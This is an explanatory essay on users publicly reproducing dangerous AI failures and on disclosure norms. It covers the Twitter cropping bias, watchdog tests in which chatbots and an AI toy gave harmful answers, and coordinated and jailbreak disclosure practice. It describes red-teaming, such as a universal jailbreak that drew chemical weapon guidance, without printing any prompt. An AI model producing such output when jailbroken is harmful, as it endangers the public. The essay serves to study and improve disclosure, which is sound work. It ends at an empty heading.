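# Public reproduction of dangerous AI failures by users: accountability, imitation and disclosure norms

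## What public reproduction of an AI failure is

Public reproduction of an AI failure means making a known or suspected failure of an AI system happen again and publishing the result. The system may be a chatbot, an image generator, a car's driving software, or an agent, which is a model that acts on a user's behalf by sending mail, spending money or running code. Ordinary users, journalists, researchers and campaigners all do it. People disagree about whether it gets dangerous products repaired or mostly teaches strangers how to do harm. Specialists in software security and suicide prevention were arguing over similar questions long before chatbots existed.

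In a hypothetical case, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether he can add ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot answers yes without a warning, although taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding. He vaguely remembers a pharmacist telling him about this risk, so he asks again in a new conversation and gets the same answer. He then posts a screenshot, and by evening a few thousand people have seen it.

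### Four acts

A user who sees a chatbot fail can report the failure by telling the company or his friends what it answered, but they have only his word for it. He reproduces the failure if he asks the question again and gets the same answer. He can do this in private, and it doesn't by itself warn anyone. If he posts a screenshot of the answer, he is giving a demonstration, which is published evidence that the failure occurs. If the post also contains what a stranger would need to cause the same failure, such as the exact prompt, the product or the sequence of steps, it is also a recipe.

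A screenshot often both demonstrates a failure and shows how to reproduce it, because the question appears directly above the answer. He could crop out the question, but then readers could not check his claim and the company would have trouble tracing the failure. The details that readers need to verify a failure also let someone with bad intentions use it. How much that matters depends on the question. His is a plain one that any patient might type, so publishing it hardly helps anyone do harm.

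Reproducing an AI failure does not always confirm the user's original report. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with bromide poisoning who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought on the internet after consulting ChatGPT. His doctors never had access to his conversation with ChatGPT. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, and the response included bromide, with a remark that context matters but no specific health warning. This makes the patient's account more plausible but cannot confirm it, since nobody knows how he phrased his question or which of two versions of ChatGPT he used. The doctors did establish that an innocent question could produce that answer. According to Live Science's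 *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, when a reporter asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to terms of service under which the product is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

Different people can also perform the four acts. In September 2020 a doctoral student, Colin Madland, noticed that Twitter's automatic photo cropping always seemed to favour his face over a Black colleague's. Other users then made test images with Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell far apart, swapped their positions, and found that the preview appeared to favour McConnell either way. The method spread quickly, which was useful in this case because hundreds of strangers could check the claim at no risk to anybody. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) lists this among 15 cases in which users noticed, tested or publicised harmful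 behaviour in systems they used every day. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) draws on 17,984 tweets from the cropping case and three others, and identifies five kinds of contribution: guessing at causes, gathering evidence, passing the news on, putting it in context, and reacting emotionally, which it calls escalation. Only gathering evidence need involve running the system again.

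### Why users do it

The man with the sore back probably asked twice because he doubted what he had seen. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, often by comparing the output with other sources. Such comparisons test whether an answer is true, whereas asking the same question again tests whether the failure recurs.

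*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) reports other motives, drawn from interviews with people who try to push language models past their limits and share what they find. Most did it for fun. Many also worried about harm and thought things would go worse if nobody tested the models openly. One did not want people to believe that OpenAI's chief executive had powerful AI under control, and wanted them to see that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". Some hoped for work, and many mentioned social credit; one recalled a playful post that about 100,000 people saw. The study covered only openly shared, non-malicious attacks, so the interviews don't show the motives of someone who copies a post in order to hurt people.

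Users also reproduce failures publicly to put pressure on the company, often after a quieter attempt has failed. Li and colleagues mention YouTube creators who suspected that the site was removing advertising from LGBTQ videos and who turned to Twitter when the company did not respond. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a few users of AI companions (chatbots that people treat as friends or partners) said they had reported harmful experiences and been deflected, blamed or ignored. One recalled a lead developer telling complainants that they must have said something to set the AI off. These few accounts cannot show how common such responses are, but they explain why a user would reproduce a failure in a fresh conversation, to show that nothing they said earlier had caused it.

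Users' motives affect which failures the public sees. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT much more flattering and agreeable, and users filled social media with examples. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, found that some posts came from ordinary use while others showed responses users had set out to provoke. They also point out that this flaw was well suited to going viral because it seemed to affect everyone and made for funny or infuriating posts. A serious flaw may never get public attention if it harms only a small group and makes for dull posts.

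### What a repeat can do

Someone who wants to show that a car's driving software fails to detect pedestrians on a public road has to test it on one. The people walking there have not agreed to take part, and someone can be hurt during the test, before anything is posted. Using a closed track and a dummy removes most of the danger, but the person in the driver's seat is still at risk.

Reproducing a failure in a chatbot or an image generator produces words or pictures. The man can read the bad answer without using the ibuprofen. An interviewee in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* said of a rude reply in a private chat that if "you're the only person who sees it, who cares, right?" Any harm comes later, through what readers do with the output or the recipe. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports that testers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as vulnerable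 adolescents and obtained detailed instructions on drug use and eating disorders from ChatGPT. The test put no real adolescent at risk, but publishing the instructions in full might have.

Some outputs cause harm immediately. The same interviewee mentioned social media chatbots that people could trick into insulting third parties, who received the insult even if the user was only testing the chatbot. Sexual images of children are a harder case. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that even possessing documentary evidence of such a failure may be illegal, so a user who gets an image generator to produce such an image again, or saves a screenshot of one, may be committing a crime.

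Agents are different again because they act on real accounts and systems. If an agent wiped a user's mailbox, reproducing the failure means wiping another mailbox. This does no harm on a throwaway account filled with dummy messages. On a company's shared drive, a repeated failure harms colleagues, and an agent with access to mail or payments can affect people who don't know about the test. A chatbot can become such an agent without any change to the underlying model if its maker connects it to a calendar or a bank account.

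### Outputs that vary and models that change

Chatbots usually pick each next word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers. Earlier messages in the conversation and live web searches also make answers vary. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same prompts from two multiple-choice tests, one on social bias and one on safety. The answers were inconsistent for about 6% to 21% of prompts, depending on the test and how the model was accessed.

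Answers to longer medical tasks can vary much more. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), researchers ran an AI system ten times on each patient's unchanged data, and only 27 of 190 patients got highly consistent results. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to work through, most of them with the help of models that are now old. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. If the first person had posted the answer and the second had tried to reproduce it, the second might have concluded that nothing was wrong with the model. Newer models can also be inconsistent. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*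 (2026) includes two runs of Claude 4.7 that contradicted each other on what a secure web connection guarantees.

The opposite mistake is to treat a repeated answer as a correct one. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under five different phrasings for 77 of 200 medical exam questions. So when the man gets "yes" twice, he has some evidence that the failure is stable, but he knows only from his pharmacist that the answer is dangerous.

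The other distinguishing feature of many AI products is hosting. The model runs on the company's servers, users reach it over the internet, and the company can change it for everyone at once. For example, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the flattering ChatGPT update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) adds that by the next day free users were back on the old version and paying users were due to follow within hours. Fixing a car may require a recall in which owners drive to a workshop, although manufacturers can send some software fixes wirelessly. Fixing an implant may require a clinic visit or, at worst, surgery.

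Speed of this kind weakens one traditional reason for keeping quiet about a flaw, which is that users will stay exposed for months while the repair reaches them. It does not guarantee a repair. OpenAI went back to an earlier version and said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was still testing fixes. Hosting also makes evidence harder to check later, because a reader who tries the ibuprofen question a week after the post may be testing a different model without knowing it. If the reader can't reproduce the failure, the company could have fixed the flaw, the original post could have been a fluke, or the reader could have been lucky. With open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, the developer can publish a better version but can't fix the copies people already have.

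### The vocabulary of disclosure

A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that lets an AI system break a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has followed. Longpre and colleagues use a similar definition, which covers unwritten as well as written policies. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) instead define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Under their definition, a developer whose terms exclude medical use could argue that the ibuprofen answer was not a flaw because the man was using the product wrongly. That argument is weaker if breaking an unwritten policy against dangerous advice also counts as a flaw.

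An incident is a real event in which a flaw caused harm, loss or a policy violation. The bromide poisoning is an incident if ChatGPT's answer led to it. The man with the sore back has come to no harm, but his case is still an incident if the answer broke the company's policy.

Full disclosure means publishing a flaw with its technical details, without waiting for the developer to fix it. The man did this when he posted the question along with the answer. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period of silence, called an embargo. Security researchers have about thirty years of practice with such arrangements, according to Cattell and colleagues.

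Security researchers also use the term "proof of concept" for working code or a test that shows someone can exploit a flaw. Writing one for ordinary software can take skill, but for a chatbot it may be a single paragraph of English that any reader can reuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Nobody needed one to get the ibuprofen answer, and posts about failures often don't clearly distinguish a product that fails an honest user from one that a determined attacker manages to exploit. Longpre and colleagues observe that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and partly blame reporting channels that even experienced researchers struggle to find.

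### Three views

Some people think users should demonstrate dangerous failures in public, because publicity warns others and pressures companies to act. Others want whoever finds a failure to tell the developer first and publish later, so that people who would exploit it do not learn how before it is fixed. A more restrictive view is that dangerous tests should be left to closed tracks, test accounts and supervised laboratories, because reproducing a failure can itself injure someone.

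Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether companies fix failures they learn of privately or only those that embarrass them, how large the imitation effect is (the additional harmful acts that occur because people saw an earlier act or a report of it), and whether readers can tell a real, recurring failure from a fluke or a staged one. People also disagree about who may expose whom to risk to prove a point, which is a question of consent. The answers matter a great deal for a car on a public road or a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon. They matter little for the ibuprofen screenshot, because the test endangered nobody and reproducing it took only an everyday question.

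## The case for showing failures in public

People who want failures shown in public argue mostly from incentives. When an AI product gives dangerous answers, its users suffer most of the harm and the company pays for the repair. The company has little reason to hurry until the failure also drives away customers or damages its reputation, which happens only when outsiders know about it. It can ignore a private report or dismiss one person's story, but it will struggle to deny a failure that thousands of readers can reproduce. Supporters also argue that the millions of people who use a popular product run into failures that a small team of testers never thought to look for. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

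### Why a company might ignore a private report

The argument is familiar from software security. In a 2007 essay defending full disclosure, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued that the cost of software flaws falls largely on people other than the companies that sell the software. Such companies treat flaws as a public relations problem, he wrote, so users who want repairs have to make that problem worse. By his account, companies ignored researchers who reported flaws privately. When researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies called it theoretical and sometimes threatened to sue. Companies started fixing flaws routinely only after researchers began publishing everything.

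Schneier also thought that quiet reporting works only because companies know the finder could publish. If he is right, a researcher who always tells the company first benefits from others who don't. But his essay is one expert's account of how software companies behaved, and it includes no figures on how many reports led to repairs. His case for publishing full details is also harder to apply to chatbots. He wanted the details published because companies denied flaws without them. When a chatbot fails on a plain question, a screenshot already shows those details, but the details of a jailbreak are usually instructions for repeating it.

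A little evidence comes from inside AI companies. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at nine companies who had involved users in checking AI products for biased or harmful behaviour. Five of them wanted users' reports partly to use in arguments with their own colleagues. One technical lead said that business owners did not see a data scientist's graphs as a tangible risk, and that bad experiences from users "work way better than numbers". Another participant's company had begun this kind of testing only after bad publicity.

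Eight of the 12 participants said their companies would deal with some users' problems before others. One, who worked on a search tool for academic papers, said the business team would have to put a group of researchers from a major institution ahead of a single user from a community college, even if both raised the same concern. "It's all about [the] yelling power of the users," this participant said. This supports the claim that companies can ignore private reports, especially from people who don't matter to them commercially. A public post may give such a person some yelling power, although it gives more to someone who already has a large following.

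The same interviews suggest that public embarrassment, though it can get a flaw fixed, may also make a company less willing to let outsiders look for others. Six participants worried about damage to their company's image. One complained that users had looked for the worst output they could get and "made it into a story for social media instead of reporting back to us". Another called such fears a major reason the company still limited user testing to some of its applications. The sample was small and all the participants already cared about harmful AI behaviour, so the study can't show how often less sympathetic teams ignore reports.

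### What users showed about Twitter's cropping

The dispute over Twitter's photo previews is an unusually good test of whether a repeatable failure is good evidence, because users, outside researchers and the company all measured the same software. Twitter (now X) used a model trained on records of where people look in pictures. The model scored each part of a photo, and the software cropped the preview around the highest-scoring point. If a photo showed two faces far apart, the preview could include only one.

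The programmer Tony Arcieri posted the test with Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell on 19 September 2020. PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) reported that it had more than 76,000 retweets and 190,000 likes two days later. Some people suspected that the software selected McConnell because of his red tie, so a follow-up test swapped the two men's ties, and the crop still showed McConnell. Shen and colleagues recount that others tried different backgrounds, skin tones, cartoon characters and dogs, and used the results to argue for or against one another's theories.

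Some of these tests did not show a preference for white faces. The Next Web's *Why Twitter’s image cropping algorithm appears to have white bias* includes one by Jeremy Merrill, who used photos of Obama, Raphael Warnock, George W. Bush and Donald Trump and did not find the pattern. The researcher Vinay Prabhu used standardised portraits from an academic collection, with the same lighting, expression and position in each. According to Gizmodo, the preview showed the Black face in 52 of his 92 images. That sample is too small to settle much, since 92 tosses of a fair coin would land at least that far from an even split about one time in four.

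Twitter had tested the software itself before introducing it. In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company said it had compared 200 pairs of faces for each combination of groups and found no racial or gender bias. It admitted that it should have published the method so that outsiders could repeat the test. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest bias.

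Three Twitter researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), then ran a much larger test in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. They joined random pairs of celebrity photos side by side, using 10,000 pairs for each comparison, which cut the margin of error to about one percentage point. Twitter published the main results in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). Between a white and a Black person, the software picked the white person about 54% of the time, where an even choice would be 50%. The figure was 57% when both were women and 52% when both were men. Between a man and a woman, it picked the woman about 58% of the time, although users had suspected that it favored men.

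The users were right that the software favoured white faces, but their most famous example made the bias look far bigger than it was. The software chose McConnell every time in those photos, but people could infer very little about other photos from that. Striking examples also spread further, so the tests most people saw were not a fair sample of all the tests users ran. Showing a tendency requires many examples chosen in advance, which almost nobody on Twitter had.

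Honest testers may have disagreed partly because of the backgrounds in their photos. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately instead of joining the pairs first, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. They suggest that the software responded to contrast. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, which make light skin stand out, while Prabhu's portraits had white backgrounds. They call this explanation speculative and say it would not excuse the unequal results.

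Users also complained that Twitter's previews sometimes showed a woman's chest and cut off her head. Twitter checked 100 photos of men and 100 of women and found that only about three in each group were cropped away from the head, usually to something like the number on a sports shirt. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane then tested 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events, in front of walls covered with logos. Twitter's software cropped 138 (41%) to the body. The results are compatible, because both teams found that text, logos or accessories had drawn the crop away from the face. Women photographed at such events had good reason to complain, even if the software had not learned to focus on women's bodies. Apple's scoring model produced no such crops from the same photos and Google's software produced only three doubtful ones, so the failure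 was avoidable.

Twitter began testing uncropped previews in March 2021 and soon gave them to everyone for photos of standard shape. It also started showing people how a photo would look before they posted it. Its stated reason was that how to crop an image "is a decision best made by people". This went further than correcting the 54 to 46 split, which would have left the cropping to software. The company also published its code and held a public contest to find other biases. The contest took entries from 30 July to 6 August, according to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021). According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, the winning entry showed that the software also favored slim, young faces.

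Publicity seems to have made the difference here. In January 2019, some 20 months before the Obama test, a user pointed out that a preview of two men and two women had cut off both women's heads. Only a handful of people joined in, and Shen and colleagues found that little came of it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the complaints were about different biases and in 2020 the Black Lives Matter protests had made many people more alert to racism. Still, both complaints were about the same company's software, which changed after the one that millions of people could see.

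### What users find that testers miss

A company's testers can check only for problems that occur to them. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from photo-captioning software. After release, the team learned from users that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". In another case, an engineer noticed that Google Translate turned Persian condolences into English congratulations when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. A tester who doesn't read Persian would be unlikely to find that error.

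Some of the users in these cases were specialists. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, searched for her own name and saw an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record. She then searched for many other names to see whether such ads appeared more often with names common among Black people. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher, found that face-analysis software did not detect her face unless she wore a white mask, and went on to test several commercial products. Both found the problem by accident, as any user might, but unlike most people who post a screenshot, they had the training to turn one bad result into a proper study.

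Shen and colleagues call this everyday algorithm auditing and divide it into four phases: someone notices a problem, others hear about it, people test explanations, and someone fixes it. Many efforts stop before the last phase, and the ones that get furthest don't always have the best evidence. In one of their cases, guests on Booking.com who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question found that the site still awarded it 2.5 out of 10. They had no way to talk to each other on the site, so they put warnings in their hotel reviews. They were right, but few people heard about the problem. The company did eventually lower the minimum to 1.

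Small-business owners believed that Yelp hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. Their incomes were at stake, they had a forum to organise in, and they attracted a lot of attention. They also sued and lost, and nobody ever proved the bias. (Shen and colleagues write of almost 700 lawsuits, but the news story they cite is about almost 700 complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.) Public pressure can therefore build behind a claim that may be false, and a company may have to answer it anyway.

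The four Twitter campaigns that Li and colleagues compared show a similar mismatch between evidence and response. About 10,000 people took part in the cropping case, and only 6% of them posted more than once. Roughly 69% of the tweets were emotional reactions, 10% offered evidence and 6% proposed an explanation. Portrait AI, an app that redraws people's photos as eighteenth-century paintings, often made people of colour look white. Nearly three quarters of the tweets in that campaign contained evidence, mostly users' own portraits. The app's maker added a note apologising that the model had learned mainly from portraits of Europeans and promising to fix this soon, but had not fixed it when the researchers wrote.

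The Apple Card, a credit card, got the opposite treatment. In November 2019 a well-known programmer, David Heinemeier Hansson, tweeted that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's although they filed joint tax returns. Less than 4% of the tweets about the card offered evidence, while 85% passed on news or drew in other people, some of them celebrities. New York's financial regulator announced an investigation within days. About a year and a half later it reported finding no illegal discrimination against women, though some critics thought its methods were too weak to settle the matter.

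Li and colleagues conclude that short, angry tweets can matter as much as careful tests, because they attract journalists and officials. This conclusion fits all four cases, but the researchers chose cases that were already prominent, and they acknowledge that their figures can't establish causes. The earlier study has the same selection problem, since its researchers found their 15 cases through news stories, social media and their own memories. Neither study can show how often users demonstrate a real failure and nobody does anything, because such cases rarely make the news.

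### Watchdogs that pose as users

Campaign groups try to combine the publicity of a viral post with a planned test. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG published a test of AI toys that talk with children. Its researchers talked at length to three of them: FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, the robot Miko 3 and a toy rocket from Curio. Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, did worst. It told the researchers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail, and its safeguards weakened as conversations went on.

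OpenAI quickly cut off FoloToy's access for breaking its rules, and FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced a safety review. The bear was back on sale before the end of the month. Three toys are far too few to estimate how common such failures are, but the test didn't depend on an estimate. Shen and colleagues distinguish failures that one example can prove from failures that only a comparison can reveal. A teddy bear should never explain sexual practices to a child, so one recorded conversation is enough to prove that failure, whereas revealing the cropping bias required a comparison.

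For an August 2025 report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose testers posed as vulnerable adolescents, also repeatedly sent ChatGPT's underlying model 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. It judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how ChatGPT responds in sensitive situations. In October the group reported that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and the older GPT-4o gave 52 to the same 120 prompts. OpenAI objected that the group had used the developer interface, which lacks some of the ChatGPT app's protections, and that the results did not reflect the company's latest changes.

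OpenAI's first objection is fair, because teenagers use the app. A gap of 11 answers in 120 could also be due to chance. But even if the two models were equally bad, the newer one was no safer on these prompts two months after a widely reported test of the same kind. In March 2026 the group and CNN published a test in which researchers posed as teenage boys planning violent attacks, and eight of ten popular chatbots usually helped them. Several of the companies said they had improved their models or safeguards since the test, but outsiders can't easily check that.

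These tests have an advantage over most viral posts because the group sets the prompts beforehand and counts the safe answers too. But the group campaigns for stricter rules, and it both chooses the prompts and decides which answers are harmful. Readers can't fully check its percentages unless it also publishes the harmful answers.

### When the company fixes only the example

Critics say public demonstrations teach companies to fix whatever is embarrassing. A company that wants to stop bad publicity can block the one prompt everybody is sharing and leave the underlying cause unfixed. PIRG's own researchers were wary of this. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, welcomed the bear's withdrawal but said that removing one product was far from a systemic fix.

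In 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of his Black friends as "gorillas". Google apologised and promised to improve the software, but *Wired* found in 2018 that the app had stopped using the label, even for pictures of gorillas. Google Translate tended to assign genders by stereotype when translating from languages with gender-neutral pronouns, using "he" for some jobs and "she" for others. Google announced a fix in 2020, but Shen and colleagues note that users found the same problem in other languages in 2021.

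Blocking the label is useful because it keeps the insult from appearing again while engineers look for a better fix. It becomes a problem if they stop looking because the complaints have stopped. In both examples, the public learned that the repair was incomplete only because people knew about the original failure and tried variations of it. If Alciné had reported the label privately and Google had quietly blocked it, hardly anyone would have thought to search for gorillas three years later.

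Twitter was able to remove the cause because cropping was a separate feature that it could give up without much loss. A chatbot's dangerous answer doesn't come from a separate part that engineers can take out, so a narrow fix is more tempting. If the warfarin patient's screenshot goes viral, the chatbot's developer might add a warning about ibuprofen within a day. But the chatbot might go on recommending naproxen, a similar painkiller that also raises the risk of bleeding for people on warfarin. Anyone who saw the post could check by asking about naproxen, but few people are likely to do so once the original question gets a safe answer.

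## The case for reporting privately first

The ibuprofen screenshot is safe to post, but an input that gets a chatbot to explain how to build a chemical weapon is not. A public post would give that input to everyone at once, including the few people who want such a weapon, and the developer might only then start work on a fix. People who favour coordinated disclosure want to give the developer time to work on a fix before they publish.

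### From report to publication

A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software can report it to the company herself, with the steps needed to reproduce it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), for example, to acknowledging a report within three business days. If she can't reach the company or wants help, she can go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, an established go-between in software security. CERT/CC tries to verify the flaw and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time.

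If CERT/CC takes the case, it contacts the company and plans an embargo, typically 45 days from its first attempt at contact, which in this example would end on 15 April. Meanwhile, CERT/CC helps the company develop and test a fix and warn other firms that build on the same software. One or two weeks before the embargo ends, it sends the company and the researcher a draft of the public notice for comment. CERT/CC then publishes the notice, and usually the company or the researcher publishes one too. Ideally, users hear about the flaw on the same day that a fix is available to them.

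The date normally stands even if the company has no fix. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, so a shorter deadline would not produce faster repairs. But it also argues that if flaws stayed secret until companies chose to fix them, the people who found them would feel they had to publish to force the companies to act. This is close to Schneier's point about publicity, except that the company learns of the threat in advance and can avoid most of the embarrassment by fixing the flaw. A company that disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment can have its own statement included in the notice.

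Some companies never reply to private reports. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats a company as unresponsive if it has ignored repeated messages for at least two weeks and the agreed date has passed. If no date was agreed, a company counts as unresponsive six weeks after its last reply. The researcher may then publish, preferably after sending the company a copy a few days earlier, or ask a coordinator to step in. If the company reads the report and declines to act, she no longer has to keep the report private. When CERT/CC gets no answer, it tries to alert other affected firms, sends the company a reminder and publishes. The researcher may publish on her own at any time, even while CERT/CC is handling the case.

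The embargo ends immediately if there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw, because by then secrecy mainly hides the flaw from people who could protect themselves.

### Adapting the steps to AI

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system may not know whose product it is, as they usually would with a word processor. The same input may work on several companies' models, and each model may be built into dozens of apps under other names. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise three proposals from *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 specialists in AI, law, security and policy.

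They want finders to fill in a standard flaw report that names the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identifies the policy it breaks. For bad answers, the report should also state how often they appear. That would help with a failure like the ibuprofen answer, since an employee who tries the question once and gets a safe reply might otherwise close the case. They also want developers to run reporting programmes that accept anonymous submissions, offer rewards, cover safety as well as security, and promise not to sue careful testers. Finally, they propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone who could help, from the model's developer to the makers of apps built on it. The center would also set the embargo for sensitive flaws and decide on requests to extend it.

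Longpre and colleagues have since built a tool, FLARE-AI, that does part of this. They first compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and public databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems let a reporter stay anonymous. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms have between seven and 53 questions. Only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although report handlers consider this critical for deciding what to deal with first.

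FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already harmed someone, whether a person with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the tool stops the submission and directs the user to the right authorities. Otherwise the user must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The tool turns the answers into a report that other organisations' software can read. The user can download the report without sending it, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. If the report names a model, the tool adds that model's developer and other relevant recipients to the list. It doesn't keep a central store of reports, which would be an obvious target for thieves.

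This solves a problem for researchers, who told the team that they often had to fill in several long forms about one flaw. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and several organisations have committed to receiving the tool's reports. But the people who tested early versions were security researchers describing flaws they had already found, so the trial provides little evidence about ordinary users. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sending a report to ten companies also doesn't oblige any of them to act on it.

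### When silence has no end date

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that private reporting currently fails the people who try it. Both have found serious jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, in a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). He emailed a report to the company's address for safety problems, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

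One ignored email can't show how often companies ignore such reports, but it shows a difficulty with applying CERT/CC's rules to AI. A software researcher who hears nothing for six weeks can publish, and the company knows it. Barton-Cooper could hardly publish a working route to a chemical weapon, so the company had little to fear from him. Ten months later, he disclosed that the company had not answered, but he did not publish the jailbreak. The more dangerous a recipe is, the less believable the threat to release it, and private reporting then depends on the developer's goodwill or on pressure from someone else.

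According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either have no disclosure programme or exclude jailbreaks from it. Google has said that such programmes are the wrong tool because these problems need long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on buttons inside its products, such as a thumbs-down, and on a legal complaint form. Users who press the thumbs-down get no acknowledgement, and the form carries a warning that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken".

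OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, and its agreement covered all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. Unlike an embargo, these agreements have no end date. They may also stop a researcher from telling a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal implications of such an agreement before they report anything.

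Developers have a reason for these terms, because if a jailbreak produces weapon instructions and the fix is imperfect, the exact input may stay dangerous for a long time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret permanently. They object that the current terms also hide the fact that someone broke the safeguards, and that hiding this protects the company's reputation more than the public.

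They also object that each developer judges for itself how severe a jailbreak is, often by criteria it doesn't publish. A developer that boasts of surviving outside tests has a motive to rate findings as less severe. Fear of lawsuits may strengthen that motive, since a written record that a company knew about a danger could help a plaintiff show negligence.

Their claim that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere to report is a little too strong. Anthropic's public bounty terms of May 2026 exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. Still, xAI had an address too. In the same terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to say nothing about a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may. The terms set no deadline for that confirmation.

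Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes right away:

- let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and tell governments and other affected developers;
- publish the criteria for judging severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert;
- accept reports all year and across many kinds of harm;
- routinely share jailbreak data and countermeasures with one another.

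In the longer run they want an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, to receive jailbreaks, grade them, notify every affected developer at the same time under a limited embargo, and make sure the finder is paid and credited. It would also publish how long each developer takes to fix the jailbreaks reported to it. Outsiders can't see this today, so neither supporters nor critics of private reporting can show how well it works for AI. The two writers would benefit professionally from paid and better organised channels, but the contract terms they quote are easy to check. OpenAI had already moved partway on one point when, on 9 July 2026, it made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but it kept the non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026).

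### Claude Fable 5

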